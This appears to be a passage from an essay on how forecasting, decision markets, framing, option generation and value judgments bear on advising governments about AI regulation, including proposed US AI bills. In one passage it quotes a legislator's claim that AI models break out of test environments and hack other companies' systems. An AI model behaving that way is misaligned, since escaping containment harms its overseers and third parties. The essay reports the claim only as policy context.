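| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
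| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from bypassing an AI model's restrictions, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If the figures are right and can be read as causal, the safeguards would cut the chance of 100,000 or more deaths in 2028 by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 deaths on average. A minister could compare that directly with the cost of the safeguards.

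Whether the figures measure the safeguards' effect depends on what the experts imagined. They took AI's abilities as given, which removes one confounder. But if they pictured governments requiring screening only after a narrow escape, their 0.4% describes an unusually dangerous world, and the safeguards would do more good than the figures suggest. No one can score the forecasts in a reasonable time either, because at 0.3% a year such an epidemic would happen about once in 300 years.

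The panel's forecasts of AI progress proved wrong much sooner. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Their conditional forecasts can still be useful despite that mistake, because a policymaker who learns that AI has reached this level can use the 1.5% forecast.

Researchers can score a causal forecast when somebody runs a randomized trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues,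 reports their predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The superforecasters came closest for both groups of novices. They were nearly right about the novices who had only the internet, but predicting that group's results is much like making a plain forecast. They did little better than the virologists at predicting the difference that language models would make. This is one trial, and the gaps between the groups of forecasters are not statistically significant. Only about nine novices succeeded across both groups, so the trial also can't rule out a small benefit from the models. Still, it is a rare check on a causal forecast that people with strong forecasting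 records made about an AI policy question.

The trial also measured only one step toward an epidemic. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimate.

### Markets that guide decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations let people bet on the results of their decisions. To decide on the approval rule, a government could open one market on the chance of a severe incident if the rule passes and another on the chance if it doesn't. It would choose the option with the lower forecast risk and refund the bets in the other market. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

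The refunds create a problem because forecasts about the rejected option are never scored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market prices imply a 60% chance for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert, who earns money by making the prices more accurate, believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. Correcting only A's price would earn nothing, because the manager would still hire B and cancel the market on A. So the expert pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert is rewarded for correcting A's price and loses nothing on B, because that market is cancelled.

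Advisers have the same opportunity even without a market. If an adviser persuades a minister to require approval by exaggerating the danger of not requiring it, that forecast will never be scored, because the minister did require it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment system can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, nothing an expert says about it can affect the payment. They propose choosing at random, with the better option much more likely, and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen so that every forecast counts equally on average. For example, if the worse option has a 5% chance, the score for a forecast about it is multiplied by 20 when the decision maker chooses it.

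Choosing at random also deals with confounders, because a warning doesn't change the odds that the law is chosen. Dynomight describes a version with a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker is free to decide, including by following the market. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision is made by coin flip.

Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that decision makers can usually do without dice. He says the bias arises only when new information appears after people set the prices and that information affects the decision. The warning example fits. If the market ran on the day of the vote, everyone would know whether there had been a warning, and the prices would show that the law halves the risk. He recommends announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade.

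In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight is less hopeful and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. B is the better bet even though A is slightly more likely to land heads, because if traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its backers will get their money back. Someone ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about B a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders had bid B well above A. Hanson quotes Dynomight conceding that the prices were right by the close.

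Hanson's advice would therefore help when a decision is made at a known time using public information. It suits AI legislation less well, because a bill takes months, during which new models and incidents may appear, and a minister with classified intelligence can hardly trade on it. The remaining option is random choice.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise adopt. This does less harm than adopting bad ideas at random, but it corrects only the forecasts of what happens without a change. Dropping the approval rule raises the expected loss from 25 to 30, so a 5% chance of dropping it raises the expected loss by only 0.25.

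Governments will still rarely accept randomization. If a severe incident followed, the minister would have to explain that the government had abandoned a rule it expected to halve the risk because of a die roll. Companies and voters expect reasons for a law, and a legislature that had just voted for approval would be under great pressure to ignore the die. If it did, traders would stop believing that the die would be obeyed. Even Dynomight hopes that NATO would not randomize a decision about a no-fly zone.

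A smaller chance of a random decision might be easier to accept. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes choosing at random only 0.1% of the time, with stakes a thousand times larger to keep traders interested. But Chen and colleagues show that the organizer's maximum possible loss grows as the chance shrinks. One reader pointed out that the scheme works only for decision makers who agree to it. A government could not use it to forecast the effects of a rival country's AI policy.

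Close votes can substitute for choosing a policy at random. Dynomight describes Hanson's suggestion that, for elections, bets count only if the result is nearly a tie and so nearly random. Markets on a bill could work the same way, though a law that passes by one vote may be weaker in practice than one with broad support.

Another approach is to score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring them on how well they predict evidence that the decision maker already holds in private. A minister might use the unpublished results of a small trial of the approval rule. The forecasters' pay then doesn't depend on which option the minister picks, so the minister can always pick the one that looks best. The evidence has to be a reasonable guide to how the policy would turn out, and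 forecasters must not see it in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer have tested the idea only in computer simulations, with two options and evidence that was correct two-thirds of the time.

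## Framing the problem and generating options

In tournaments, benchmarks and decision markets, somebody else has already decided what to ask the forecaster, when the question closes and what will count as "yes". In a decision market, the options are also already chosen, because traders can bet only on policies that have a market. An adviser usually starts with a much vaguer request. For example, a minister may be worried about AI and want to know what to do, and the adviser has to work out what the problem is before anyone can forecast anything.

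Framing a decision means settling what it is about. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a decision frame as the decision maker's conception of the possible acts, their outcomes, and the contingencies that connect the two. In the approval example, the acts are requiring approval and not requiring it. The outcomes are an incident that costs 100 and a rule that costs 10, and the contingencies are the 30% risk and the assumption that approval halves it.

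### Same odds, opposite choices

Tversky and Kahneman showed that a change of wording can reverse a choice even when every probability stays the same. They asked 152 students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose A.

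Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C is the same program as A, and D is the same as B, but 78% chose D. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

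A better forecaster could not have helped these students, because the story told them to treat the probabilities as exact. (Some may have read "200 saved" as at least 200 and "400 will die" as at least 400, which would make the two choices different and the reversal less irrational.)

Another result in the same article is closer to the minister's problem. In an unpublished study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it more when they read that it fully protected against one of two equally likely strains than when they read that it worked in half of cases. The approval rule also halves a risk. If half of all incidents came from one type of model, an adviser could describe a rule for that type either as halving the danger or as eliminating the danger from that type. The minister would probably like the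 rule more if it were described the second way. An adviser with an excellent forecasting record could therefore steer the decision without misstating any probability.

### Solving the wrong problem

Statisticians worry about seeing an effect that isn't there and about missing a real one. People who study decisions add an error of the third kind, which is solving the wrong problem. The answer may be correct, but the decision maker should have asked a different question.

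Suppose the adviser's 30% is exactly right, but two-thirds of the risk comes from models that companies are still testing or using internally. Requiring approval before release can't reduce that part, and it halves only the remaining 10 percentage points, so the chance of an incident falls from 30% to 25%. The expected loss is then 25 + 10 = 35 with the rule and 30 without it. The advice was wrong despite the accurate forecast because the adviser and the minister had both assumed that release was the dangerous moment.

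People could plausibly make this mistake. In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A model in a test environment has usually not been released. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

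### Three ways to pose the AI problem

Much of the disagreement about AI governance is about which problem to solve. The table lists three common versions of the problem and the advice that tends to go with each.

| The problem is | Failure means | The minister would want a forecast of | Typical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a race between states | a rival country gets ahead | when the rival's best model will match the best one at home | light rules at home, export controls on chips, protection against theft |
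| product safety | a company's model harms people | the chance of a severe incident | binding standards, tests, liability |
| concentration of power | a few companies or officials gain control that nobody can check | the share of computing power held by the largest developers | competition law, wider access, limits on government use of AI |

One adviser could forecast all three quantities superbly and still have no idea which row the minister should be in.

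The choice of row can reverse the advice on approval. Suppose the minister comes to see AI as a race and counts the delay to domestic developers as a further loss of 10. This raises the rule's own loss to 20 and its decision threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. At the same 30% risk, the expected loss is 35 with the rule and 30 without it, so the minister should drop the rule. A minister who worries about concentrated power might object to approval because it lets officials decide who may release a model and favors companies that can afford the paperwork.

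The debate over the original FRONTIER Act shows how a frame can turn state AI laws from a solution into a problem. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill, proposed in July 2026, which would set uniform national standards partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, spoke of both keeping the United States the global leader in AI and protecting Americans from catastrophe. For someone trying to stay ahead, fifty sets of rules are an obstacle. Jacobs, who starts from the view that no industry should police itself, wants federal law to be a floor that states can build on. The coalition that wrote to the Senate, which includes Consumer Reports, takes the same position. Both sides could agree on how many states will pass AI laws next year and still disagree about whether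 those laws are a problem.

Forecasts have some bearing on which frame to use. If a rival is likely to stay three years behind, a minister has less reason to think about AI mainly as a race. But the adviser has to think to ask about the rival, and then notice that the answer changes what the decision is about.

### Why the questions that score well are often the wrong ones

A good tournament question resolves soon, has an answer that nobody can dispute, and is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. Organizers also need dozens of them. These requirements favor questions like "Will the House pass an AI safety bill by July?" over ones like "Would government evaluators inside an AI company notice a dangerous model in time?", even though the second answer would be much more useful to a legislator deciding how to vote. Tournaments also have no questions about policies that nobody has thought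 of yet.

In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), the think tank IFP uses the 2011 decision to intervene in Libya as an example and asks whether outside forecasters could have helped officials understand how likely the country was to collapse. Perhaps they could have, but only if an official had thought to ask about collapse as well as the military campaign.

IFP also points out that forecasting can improve the questions, because experts have to decide what they want to know when they break a large issue into specific, testable parts. The question about evaluators could become "If engineers hide ten dangerous flaws in a test model, how many will the evaluators find within a month?" Anyone could score forecasts on that question, and the answer would be relevant to the vote. But the forecasting score would go to whoever predicted the number, even though thinking of the question took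 skill at framing.

### How few options people think of

Once the minister has the right problem, someone has to think of possible ways to solve it. The psychologist Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma called this skill act generation and studied it in a series of experiments, some of them reported in *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). Their basic method was to give people a realistic problem and ask for every action that might solve it.

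Several studies found that college students rarely came up with all the actions worth considering. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) reports that participants in an early experiment thought of 12 actions each on average, with a range from 2 to 35. Substantial cash incentives improved neither the number nor the quality of students' ideas.

Engelmann and Gettys then asked 12 psychology graduate students, who knew the problem firsthand, how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. The students had unlimited time. When they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue, and they had another week to think of more. They averaged 26 distinct actions, about twice as many as the earlier participants, who had worked on a different problem.

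The researchers pooled everyone's ideas and removed duplicates, which left 180. The average student had thought of about a seventh of these, and the most prolific, with 63, about a third. Many of the 180 were small variations, and most students had at least one idea in every broad category. The students differed more at the next level of detail, where one covered 8 types of action and another covered 26. They later rated the best ideas for cost and likely effect. The top-rated idea was to give graduate students more money, which two of the twelve students had not thought of.

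It isn't clear how much their expertise helped. In a second experiment, the same graduate students beat undergraduates on a problem where knowing psychology helped little or not at all. They also scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, so Engelmann and Gettys suspected that general inventiveness explained the results. They cite related studies in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as limited as non-experts when suggesting possible explanations for a problem in their own field.

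None of these experiments measured forecasting, so they can't show whether good forecasters are also good at finding options. They do suggest that asking several advisers for options separately and combining the lists is an easy remedy. An AI system can also produce many lists quickly, and experiments in simulated worlds give some evidence that AI advice adds useful plans.

### Organizations that consider one option

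A minister who asks "Should we require approval or not?" is choosing between one proposal and the status quo. Paul Nutt, a professor of management at Ohio State University, found that most organizations decide this way. Over nearly 20 years, he built a database of decisions by companies, government agencies and non-profits. For each case, he asked a top official to suggest a decision and name two executives who knew about it, according to Ohio State University's *effective decision making tactics*.

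*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 decisions in the US and Canada and reports that half failed. Nutt blamed managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives or used their power to push a plan through. Managers who set objectives and searched freely did better. Two blog posts give more detailed figures from his work secondhand. *The problem of decision choice* (mrzepczynski, 2019), written for investors, cites a book by Steven Johnson as saying that only 29% of the decisions involved more than one alternative, and that people actively looked for options beyond the initial ones in only 15%. *How more options can help make better decisions faster* gives failure rates of 52% for decisions with one option and 32% for those with several.

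The gap of 20 percentage points probably overstates the effect of considering a second option. Organizations that develop alternatives may also have better managers, more money or a less urgent problem, and any of these could explain some of their success. The officials also chose which decisions to put forward. "Failure" is an odd measure for policy advice, too. In a later analysis of 376 decisions, Nutt counted a decision as a failure if the organization never put it to use. By that standard, a harmful AI law would count as a success if a government fully enforced it. His figures are better evidence that organizations seldom look for alternatives than of how much this harms their decisions.

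### What one more option is worth

The loss in the approval example can be calculated exactly. Suppose someone suggests independent audits of AI developers, which cost 3 and cut the risk of an incident by a third (these numbers are also invented). The expected loss with audits is 66.7p + 3.

| Chance of an incident | Loss with no rule | Loss with audits | Loss with approval | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
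| 0.05 | 5 | 6.3 | 12.5 | no rule |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9.7 | 15 | audits |
| 0.30 | 30 | 23 | 25 | audits |
| 0.40 | 40 | 29.7 | 30 | audits |
| 0.60 | 60 | 43 | 40 | approval |

Audits are the best of the three options when p is between 0.09 and 0.42. At p = 0.3, they save the minister 2 compared with approval, which was the best option before audits were considered.

A sharper forecast will often be worth less than that, and it is worth nothing if it can't change the choice. When the minister could choose only between approval and no rule, the forecaster who could separate a risk of 0.1 from one of 0.5 was worth 2.5, slightly more than the audits. Once the minister can also choose audits, that forecaster is worth only about 0.7, because audits are the best choice at 0.1 and almost as good as approval at 0.5.

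The audit option also makes bad forecasts less damaging. Without it, an adviser who says 10% when the true probability is 30% persuades the minister not to adopt any rule, which leads to a loss of 5. If audits are available, the minister makes the right choice despite the same mistaken forecast.

The minister does need to know how well audits work. If the risk is 30%, audits are better than approval only if they cut the risk by more than about 27%, and better than doing nothing only if they cut it by more than 10%. Adding audits as an option therefore makes it less important to forecast the incident and more important to forecast the policy's effect.

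The list is still incomplete, since the minister could require both audits and approval. People easily miss combinations like this. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once, one between gains and one between losses. The most popular pair of choices, picked by 73%, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another available pair gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3% picked it. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better one.

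If audits and approval worked independently, so that approval halved whatever risk the audits left, requiring both would leave a third of the original risk at a cost of 13. The combination would do as well as audits alone at p = 0.3 and better at any higher p. But auditors and a licensing agency would probably tend to find the same faults, which would make the combination less effective. If it cut the risk by less than 57%, audits alone would remain the best choice up to p = 0.42.

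Engelmann and Gettys point out that however well people evaluate their options, they can do no better than the best one on their list. For example, a perfect forecaster who has never heard of audits will recommend approval if it is the best option they know of, even when an audit would be better.

### The options before Congress

American legislators have a fairly wide range of options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and that includes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July.

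| Proposal | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organizations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent organizations | developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside AI companies | government safety standards, tests before internal use as well as release, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

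The MONITOR Act resembles the minister's approval rule. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors have published only as a draft, addresses the danger from unreleased models. It also contains the liability law, which a minister choosing only between an approval rule and no rule would have overlooked.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. The 30% forecast covers three years. If the risk is spread evenly over them, a rule that starts halfway through cuts the risk by a quarter instead of a half. If the costs also start late, the rule saves 2.5 instead of 5. Starting sooner is another option, and may be worth more than any difference in how the bills organize their tests.

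Legislators can also recombine provisions from different bills. Independent testing, approval, liability, coverage of internal use and limits on growth are five separate choices, and if each is either included or left out, there are 32 possible laws. Some would make little sense, but a bill could combine MONITOR's approval provision with SAFE's liability provision.

Other members of Congress have proposed measures that none of the three contains. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.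 The ban also changes the question from how to make such systems safe to whether anyone should build them.

An adviser has to describe the option of passing no law as carefully as the other options. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The United States could therefore have approval and audits without a new law. An adviser who compared the MONITOR Act with a world of unchecked releases would credit it with benefits that the country may already have. The law would instead make the current arrangement harder for a company to ignore or a later president to abandon.

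### Explanations and percentages

IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on British policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most useful material he received and circulated was qualitative explanation of what was going on, rather than forecasts, because it helped officials think about their options and the likely consequences. Story adds that someone worried about an outbreak wants to know how the virus will spread and how to stop it, as well as the probability of a given number of cases.

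This is one adviser's secondhand recollection, but it makes sense because nobody can tell from a probability of 30% what to do about it. An explanation of how incidents happen shows where a government could intervene, and may suggest an option that nobody had listed. IFP compares this to building for earthquakes, where engineers will always need a geologist, however well someone else can predict the next earthquake.

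Forecasters can reply that a good forecast includes its reasoning, which can serve the same purpose. IFP agrees that the reasoning may be more useful than the number, because it can expose an assumption the policymaker had not noticed or supply a dissenting view. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the 30% came from models that companies had not released. A forecaster who wrote that down, instead of giving only the 30% figure, would have shown the minister that a rule about releases would not cover the models that mattered most.

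How well this reply works depends on whether forecasters write down their reasoning and whether that reasoning is good. Tournaments score only the probabilities, so someone who wants to win will spend time on more forecasts rather than on clearer explanations. Averaging forecasts makes this worse, because the explanations behind them can't be averaged. AI forecasters have the advantage of being able to produce a long report with every answer, but their forecasting scores don't measure the quality of those reports. A probability is still worth having alongside the explanation, because an adviser whose account of the world is wrong will eventually get the probabilities wrong too.

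### Testing an adviser's framing and options

Framing and option generation are harder to score than forecasts, but a government could test both before it hires an adviser.

The simplest test of framing follows Tversky and Kahneman. The examiner describes one decision in two ways, with identical probabilities and outcomes, and checks whether the adviser's recommendation changes. People may remember the first version, so the examiner has to present the two versions some weeks apart or give them to different people. An AI adviser is easier to test because the examiner can give each version to a fresh copy. The test only shows whether wording sways the adviser, so an adviser could pass and still be working on the wrong problem.

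A test for errors of the third kind would need cases where the question is flawed. For example, the examiner could give the adviser a file in which most past incidents involved unreleased models, ask whether to require approval before release, and see whether the adviser challenges the question. Other cases should have sound questions, or advisers will learn to challenge everything. The examiner should also decide in advance what counts as noticing the flaw, because almost any remark looks perceptive in hindsight.

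Engelmann and Gettys have already supplied most of a method for measuring how well people generate options. They arranged the pooled ideas in a tree, running from broad categories through types of action to specific proposals, and compared each person's list with the whole tree. A government could give the same policy problem to twenty advisers, pool their proposals and have other people rate them without knowing who suggested what. In the original experiment, the graduate students rated a pool that contained their own ideas. Each adviser would get a score for coverage and, more usefully, a score for how far their best option fell short of the best in the pool. In the approval example, at a 30% risk, an adviser who missed audits would fall short by 2.

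The examiner should limit the length of the lists, especially for AI advisers, which could otherwise score well by proposing hundreds of options that the minister would have to sort through. Even then, the scores would depend on the raters' opinions of what would work, since nobody will try most of the options. The pool is also only a lower bound on the possible options, as Engelmann and Gettys say of their own tree, because more people would have added more ideas. The scores therefore won't penalize advisers for missing the best policy if all twenty miss it.

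## Weighing values

Two advisers can agree on every forecast and every option and still rightly give different advice. Suppose a severe AI incident would kill 4,000 people and destroy $20 billion of property. One adviser values preventing a death at $20 million, so the incident counts as a loss of $100 billion, the figure used in the approval example. The other values it at $10 million, which makes the loss $60 billion. US regulators have recently used figures of roughly $10 million to $14 million. Both advisers accept the 30% forecast, the cost of each rule and the estimates of how well each rule works.

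| Option | Expected loss if an incident counts as 100 | Expected loss if an incident counts as 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 18 |
| Audits | 23 | 15 |
| Approval | 25 | 19 |

For the second adviser, approval is worse than doing nothing. If the minister could choose only between approval and doing nothing, the advisers would give opposite recommendations and neither would have made a mistake. Audits are the best option under both advisers' values, so adding an option can sometimes let advisers with different values agree on a recommendation.

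The choice depends on the forecast probability of the incident multiplied by the loss. An adviser who forecasts 30% and rates the loss at 60 will therefore give the same advice as one who forecasts 18% and rates it at 100. A minister who hears only "don't require approval" can't tell whether the adviser thinks the incident is unlikely or considers it less serious.

### Should experts only report probabilities?

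Perhaps experts should supply the probabilities and leave the values to the minister. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether this is possible.

Rudner (1953) held in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid value judgments because they have to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

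Jeffrey (1956) reversed this argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, he argued, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and just report how probable they are. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician inoculating a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. A scientist who simply declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe" can't apply both standards, and always using the stricter one would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist gives both of them the same probability, each can make the right decision.

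Rudner had already considered this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among several difficulties that "may be fatal" to his own view.

Forecasting tournaments suggest a better answer than Jeffrey's. A forecaster can say 30% without regarding that figure as established, because it is more like a bet. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe, however terrible the event would be. If a forecaster raised the figure to 50% because an incident would be so bad, that would lead the minister to count the harm twice, once in the probability and once in the loss.

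### Values that enter before the number

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values enter scientific work well before scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in that decision. Douglas argues that scientists also run this risk when they choose methods, interpret results and decide what to record as data.

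In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumors. Other pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and again in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumor counts. In 1990, the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

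A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous risks burdening industry for nothing, but calling them all harmless could endanger people's health. The 1990 reading contributed to weaker regulation in Maine. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, but they could recognize the two higher doses from the liver damage on the slides.

The pathologists could have reported how unsure they were. But Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an estimate of error can also be wrong, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Sometimes nobody knows the error rate, as with death certificates that list certain rare cancers. She doesn't think this permits wishful thinking, because values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't take the place of evidence.

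Forecasts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Suppose an adviser bases a forecast on past incidents, half of them clearly severe and half borderline. Counting only the clear cases gives a forecast of 15%, and counting them all gives 30%. If an incident counts as 100, approval looks better than no rule only when the forecast is above 20%, so the result depends on whether the adviser counts the borderline cases. The adviser can report both figures, but a forecast may involve dozens of such choices, too many for a minister to read.

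It may still be possible to separate the evidence from the values afterwards. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk*, discusses two 1981 EPA assessments of formaldehyde that used the same data but came to opposite conclusions about its potential to cause cancer. Mayo accepts that value judgments enter such assessments, but argues that one can still determine what the data do and do not show. An adviser on AI could help by publishing the list of incidents and how each was classified, so that someone with different values could count them again.

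### How far the division works for AI policy

Jeffrey's division of labor works well for a question with fixed criteria, such as whether an AI incident will kill more than 100 people before 2030. The forecaster has few value judgments to make, and the same probability can help a minister, an insurer and a hospital deciding whether to keep a backup system. But whoever wrote the question made value judgments in choosing to count deaths and leave out lost jobs or the concentration of power.

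The division works less well when the adviser has to simplify. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers, partly because of how they have to communicate. If a minister wants to hear "low", "medium" or "high", the adviser has to pick a word for 30%, and may pick "high" for fear that the minister will ignore "medium". At a Harvard Kennedy School panel in June, Tetlock complained that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Giving the number avoids this particular problem.

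Douglas and Steele are right that the division can't be complete. It is still worth attempting, because ministers can correct for a value judgment that the adviser has disclosed. But they can do this only if they know what they value, and many people are surprisingly bad at saying what matters to them.

### Objectives that people forget

In the payoff model of Agrawal and colleagues, it takes effort to work out how good or bad each result would be. Before doing that, a decision maker has to remember everything that matters. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well people do this for important decisions of their own.

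Researchers asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA program or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them and marked which of these they had already written down.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
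| MBA program (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA program (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students in each group missed more than half of their own objectives, even though the internship group was making the decision at the time and had a week to think. Many of the missed objectives were important. Among the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had not listed the one they ranked first. The internship group rated its missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for those it had listed.

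A master list might persuade people that they care about things they don't. To check for careless rating, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. Managers also had trouble naming all their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at the software arm of Seagate, a maker of disk drives, about what the new company should aim for. Their combined list had 39 objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that forgetting objectives led to worse decisions.

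Overlooking a harm could easily change the decision in the approval example. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units of loss from requiring approval are harm to patients who wait longer for useful medical tools. A minister who values an incident at 60 and forgets those patients will estimate the expected loss with approval at 15 instead of 19, and wrongly prefer requiring approval to having no rule, which has an expected loss of 18.

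Telling people that they have probably missed some objectives can help them list more. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), students who had listed about six objectives added only 0.55 more on average when asked to review their lists. Students who first read that people usually miss more than half of their objectives added 2.8, or 4.9 if they were also asked for at least nine more. The added objectives were about as important as the originals. Showing people a few examples at the start did not help, possibly because it anchored them. The researchers advise public agencies to ask each affected group for its own list before combining them. For the approval rule, that would mean asking patients and small developers as well as security officials.

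An AI system can also suggest objectives. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings, and compared them with lists that decision analysts had published. The AI lists' median score for completeness was 2.75 out of 7. The building list left out risks to rescuers. The AI lists also included many steps toward a goal, which can lead an analyst to count the same benefit twice. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) reports that better prompting improved the lists significantly. Keeney thought two of the original lists were better than most individuals could write, but not good enough to use in an analysis. GPT-4o Mini is now an old model, and current ones may well do better.

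### Estimating without recommending

Some governments have made Jeffrey's division a rule for organizations. American intelligence analysts estimate what is happening and what may happen, and leave recommendations to policymakers. Their official standards forbid them from shaping an assessment to favor a policy.

Analysts who estimate a risk without recommending a decision can later lower their estimate without embarrassment, while those who have publicly recommended approving a safety measure have a reason to keep theirs high. Separating the estimate from the recommendation also lets politicians who disagree about values use the same estimate, and it leaves the choice between lives and money to someone whom voters can remove.

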